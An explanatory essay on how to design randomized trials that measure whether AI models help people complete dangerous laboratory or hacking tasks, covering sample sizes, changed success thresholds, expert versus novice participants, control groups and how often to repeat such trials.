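### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by simulating it with the success rates they expected. They planned for 18.8% of people to complete the three core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, they needed about 75 people in each group, which is roughly what they got. The success rates were the problem:

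| Task | Without AI, planned | Without AI, observed | With AI, planned | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The estimate for cell culture without AI was almost exact, but for the other two tasks the actual rates were less than a third of what the researchers had planned for. They had also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the reverse happened.

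With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A textbook formula shows how many people a trial would need to do better:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Five finishers out of 76 is a rate of 6.58%, and doubling the odds raises it to 12.35%, so

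n = 7.84 × (0.0615 + 0.1082) / 0.0577² ≈ 400

That is 800 people in total, about five times as many as took part. This is an illustration, not a calculation by Hong and colleagues, and the same formula gives the approximate group sizes for other cases:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Change in odds | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | Almost tripled | 65 |
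| 55.3% | 71.2% | Doubled | 140 |
| 6.6% | 17.4% | Tripled | 140 |
| 6.6% | 12.3% | Doubled | 400 |
| 1% | 2% | Roughly doubled | 2,300 |

A study using an easier project would need fewer participants, but the project would be less like a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials in which more people have time to finish. A pilot with 50 people would have helped, since about nine would finish if the true completion rate were 18.8%, and about three if it were 6.6%. But it would have taken as long as the trial itself.

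*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about cause and effect. By the formula above, the trial would need about 680 people in each group to meet that standard. The stricter level protects against false alarms, which have been a serious problem in psychology and medicine. But it also makes a trial of any given size more likely to miss a real effect, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

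The same guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval, which is more useful here. A company that wants to show its model is safe needs evidence that rules out a large effect, and a trial may fail to find one because it is too small. The company could state beforehand the largest uplift it would accept. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people finished with or without it, ruling out a rise to 12.3% would take about 290 people in each group.

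### Changing a threshold during a trial

Hong and colleagues changed several criteria after writing them down. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, they cut the amount of product required for the milestone to a fifth because the supplied kits could not produce the original amount. After the trial ended, they also cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth. The second change matters more because virus production was part of the primary endpoint.

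The researchers changed the threshold because they had given participants too little starting material for the original one to be fair. They set the new threshold to match what their own staff achieved. This is a good reason, since a test that experienced staff would struggle to pass with the same supplies is a poor measure of what novices can do.

When the researchers changed the threshold matters as much as why. They did not yet know which participants had AI, so they could not have picked a threshold that favored one group, and the change did not raise the chance of a false alarm. If they had already compared the groups, they could have tried several thresholds and kept the one with the most striking result, perhaps without realizing it.

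Even a fair change to the threshold alters what "success" means. Forecasters who predicted the result, or policymakers who had decided what finishing rate would worry them, may have had the harder test in mind. If a study publishes the counts under both thresholds, with the date of each change, readers can judge how much the difference matters.

The researchers also had to replace their preregistered statistical test, which is unreliable with nine successes, with one better suited to small numbers. They again made the change before they knew who was in which group.

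Companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities are harder to change fairly. When Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" in 2026, it had already acknowledged that many existing models met the old wording. The new wording may be better, but anyone making that change would have known roughly where current models stood. An outside reviewer would partly substitute for the blinding possible in a trial.

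### Stages that a trial leaves out

No study of a dangerous project can include every stage. The laboratory trial, for example, left out setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and joining the tasks into one workflow.

If half of the people who finished the three tasks could also have passed the missing stages, the internet group's rate would fall from 6.6% to 3.3%. If AI doubled the share who passed those stages, the risk ratio for the whole project would be twice the measured ratio. The trial would then have underestimated AI's effect, even though it overestimated how many people finish.

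*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state which people, tasks, settings and AI systems a result applies to, and what further evidence a broader claim would need. A suitable statement for the laboratory trial would be that access to the leading models of mid-2025 did not noticeably change how many novices completed three separate tasks in eight weeks, working in a supplied laboratory without human help. The trial does not support the broader claim that AI gives novices no help in making viruses.

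Researchers could also lift restrictions on outside help, allowing both groups every other realistic source of help and varying only access to AI. That would be closer to real life, but a participant with a generous expert friend could then finish for reasons unrelated to AI. It would also be harder to keep the control group away from AI, because the friend might use it.

### Novices or experts

Some people who work on biosecurity think trials should focus on experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can finish a project with AI, the same models may have been helping experts for a year or more. Past attackers have often had training. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax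 letters.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, that would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. The two groups would pose the same danger only if a person with a doctorate were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a member of the general public.

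A ratio that large is possible if novices almost never succeed. In that case, experts account for most of the danger now, and novices could quickly overtake them once the novice success rate is no longer close to zero. Both groups are worth testing, but testing experts should give earlier warning. People with a bachelor's degree in biology may be the most useful group to add, because they far outnumber people with doctorates and need less help than novices.

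In the essay for METR, Righetti also wants trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when people follow an established procedure. Research that could be misused also needs closer oversight. Righetti recommends starting pilot studies now so that researchers can improve the methods before they urgently need them.

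Experts also differ from each other much more than novices do, so two small groups of experts may be unequal from the start. A *crossover* design can solve this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing the two results. This works well for tasks that take hours or days. For an eight-week project, it would double the length of the trial, and people would bring what they learned in the first half to the second.

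Most of the people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should be trained in AI tools or already know how to use them. Interviewees also noted that safeguards may lower performance, and that access to several models may help because participants can use one to check another. A low result from untrained people using models with safeguards on is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do at its best.

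### Finding a comparison group

A control group without AI is becoming hard to find, at least among programmers. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. A second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The developers proposed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one.

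Many developers refused to take part in the experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most.

In the data METR collected, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence about its size. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

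Novices in a laboratory pose less of a problem for now. They don't choose their own tasks, few habitually use AI for such work, and hardly anyone in the laboratory trial's internet group reported breaking the rule against using AI. That could change as people come to rely on chatbots for other tasks.

One alternative is to offer AI to some people without forbidding it to the rest, as Anthropic did with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The two groups then differ less in their AI use. In that trial, 42% of the people with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. If using AI this way raised a person's output by half and had no effect on anyone else, the seven-point difference would raise the average output of the group with free access by only about 3%, which a trial of this size could easily miss. This is another reason not to conclude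 much from the missing papers.

A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes measuring uplift without a control group. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes a person without AI (a simple program might take 80 hours), then pay people to do the tasks with the newest model. The post estimates that 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost around $10,000 per model.

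At that price, researchers could test every major release, but the results would be only as accurate as the estimates of unaided time. Developers in METR's study misjudged how much AI sped them up, and estimating unaided time requires a similar judgment. The method also suits novices poorly. Many would never finish a hard project without AI, however long they had, so there is no unaided time to estimate.

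A third option is to compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same script for training an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

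Everyone gets AI in this design, so nobody has a reason to refuse to take part, and because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. The researchers also scored the work on a scale, which let them find when one group caught up with the other. If they had measured only whether people finished a project, they would have had to compare completion rates, which would again require many participants.

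The result shows only how much better the newer model is. To estimate the benefit over having no AI, researchers would have to multiply it by the older model's uplift:

Risk ratio (new model against no AI) = risk ratio (new against old) × risk ratio (old against no AI)

For laboratory work, the second factor is very uncertain. Suppose a future trial showed that a new model exactly doubled the finishing rate compared with the models of mid-2025. Multiplying by the laboratory trial's 0.79 gives 1.58, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 5.2. The multiplication also requires similar participants and tasks in both trials. This is a problem for OpenAI's threshold, which compares a model with the tools of 2021, because comparing newer models with each other can show that the danger is growing but not how large it is.

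A trial that assigns a fixed project could underestimate how much AI helps, because a novice free to choose might pick a project that suits the model well. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now that they have AI, and uplift in the value of their work. The three can differ greatly because people switch to tasks that AI makes easier.

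### How often to run trials

The results of a long trial are out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in February 2026, six months after it ended. Aguirre and colleagues published their hacking trial in May 2026, a month after an AI agent had solved every exercise used in the trial.

Righetti's proposal for METR is a large trial every six months to check companies' quicker tests. This is a sensible compromise for models that a company hosts itself, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Righetti acknowledges that the approach fails when a release can't be reversed, such as when people have already downloaded the model. Such a model would need a trial before its release.

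The laboratory trial's $1.9 million falls between the estimated costs of two well-known biology question sets, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Companies can reuse question sets for every new model, but Righetti points out that models now outscore experts on most of them within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model in the same trial adds relatively little.

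The trial cost about $12,000 per person, so a trial of 800 people would cost close to $10 million if all costs grew in proportion, and less if some are fixed. Running a trial of that size twice a year seems unrealistic. But Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find, and detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% takes only about 80 people in each group. Trials of the original size could therefore detect a large jump, but not a slow increase.

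Righetti also mentions a continuous trial that would recruit new people as new models come out. Researchers could then follow the trend and add participants if few people finish. They would also need to keep recruiting a control group, because videos, websites and people's general familiarity with AI change over time.

Repeating trials also helps because a single result may not be typical. Another LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, reanalyzes METR's early-2025 finding that AI slowed developers down. If the effect varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics, results from repeated trials could range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. That range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a good reason not to base policy on a single trial of any kind.

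Companies also need time to act on bad news. Righetti advises them to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and to consider in advance which results would lead them to switch the safeguards on.

### Common measures

Aguirre and colleagues want researchers to agree on standard measures of uplift for hacking and to make studies of people working with AI a routine part of safety testing. They also want regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models provide.

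"Uplift" has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND researchers have used it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI, while AISI ties it to harmful tasks and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares past studies, listing "2.53×" from Anthropic's trial of written plans and "4.16×" from Zhang and colleagues' biology questions. The first is a ratio of average scores and the second appears to be an odds ratio, so the larger number does not mean that AI helped more. The paper also lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift but was too small to detect much.

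Standard tasks would make results easier to compare, but they can go out of date quickly, as the hacking exercises did. Reporting standards would last longer. They could require studies to report how many people in each group reached each stage, which stages were left out, and the exact models people used.

The guidelines recommend keeping the same model version throughout a trial, so that readers know what the researchers tested. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out, which is closer to how people use AI but makes it harder to attribute the result to any one model. Recording which model each person used, and when, would recover some of the lost information.

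If regulators require AI companies to report uplift before anyone agrees on how to measure it, the companies can choose the measure. After a trial like Anthropic's in 2025, a company could truthfully report either that AI more than doubled people's scores or that every plan had a critical failure.
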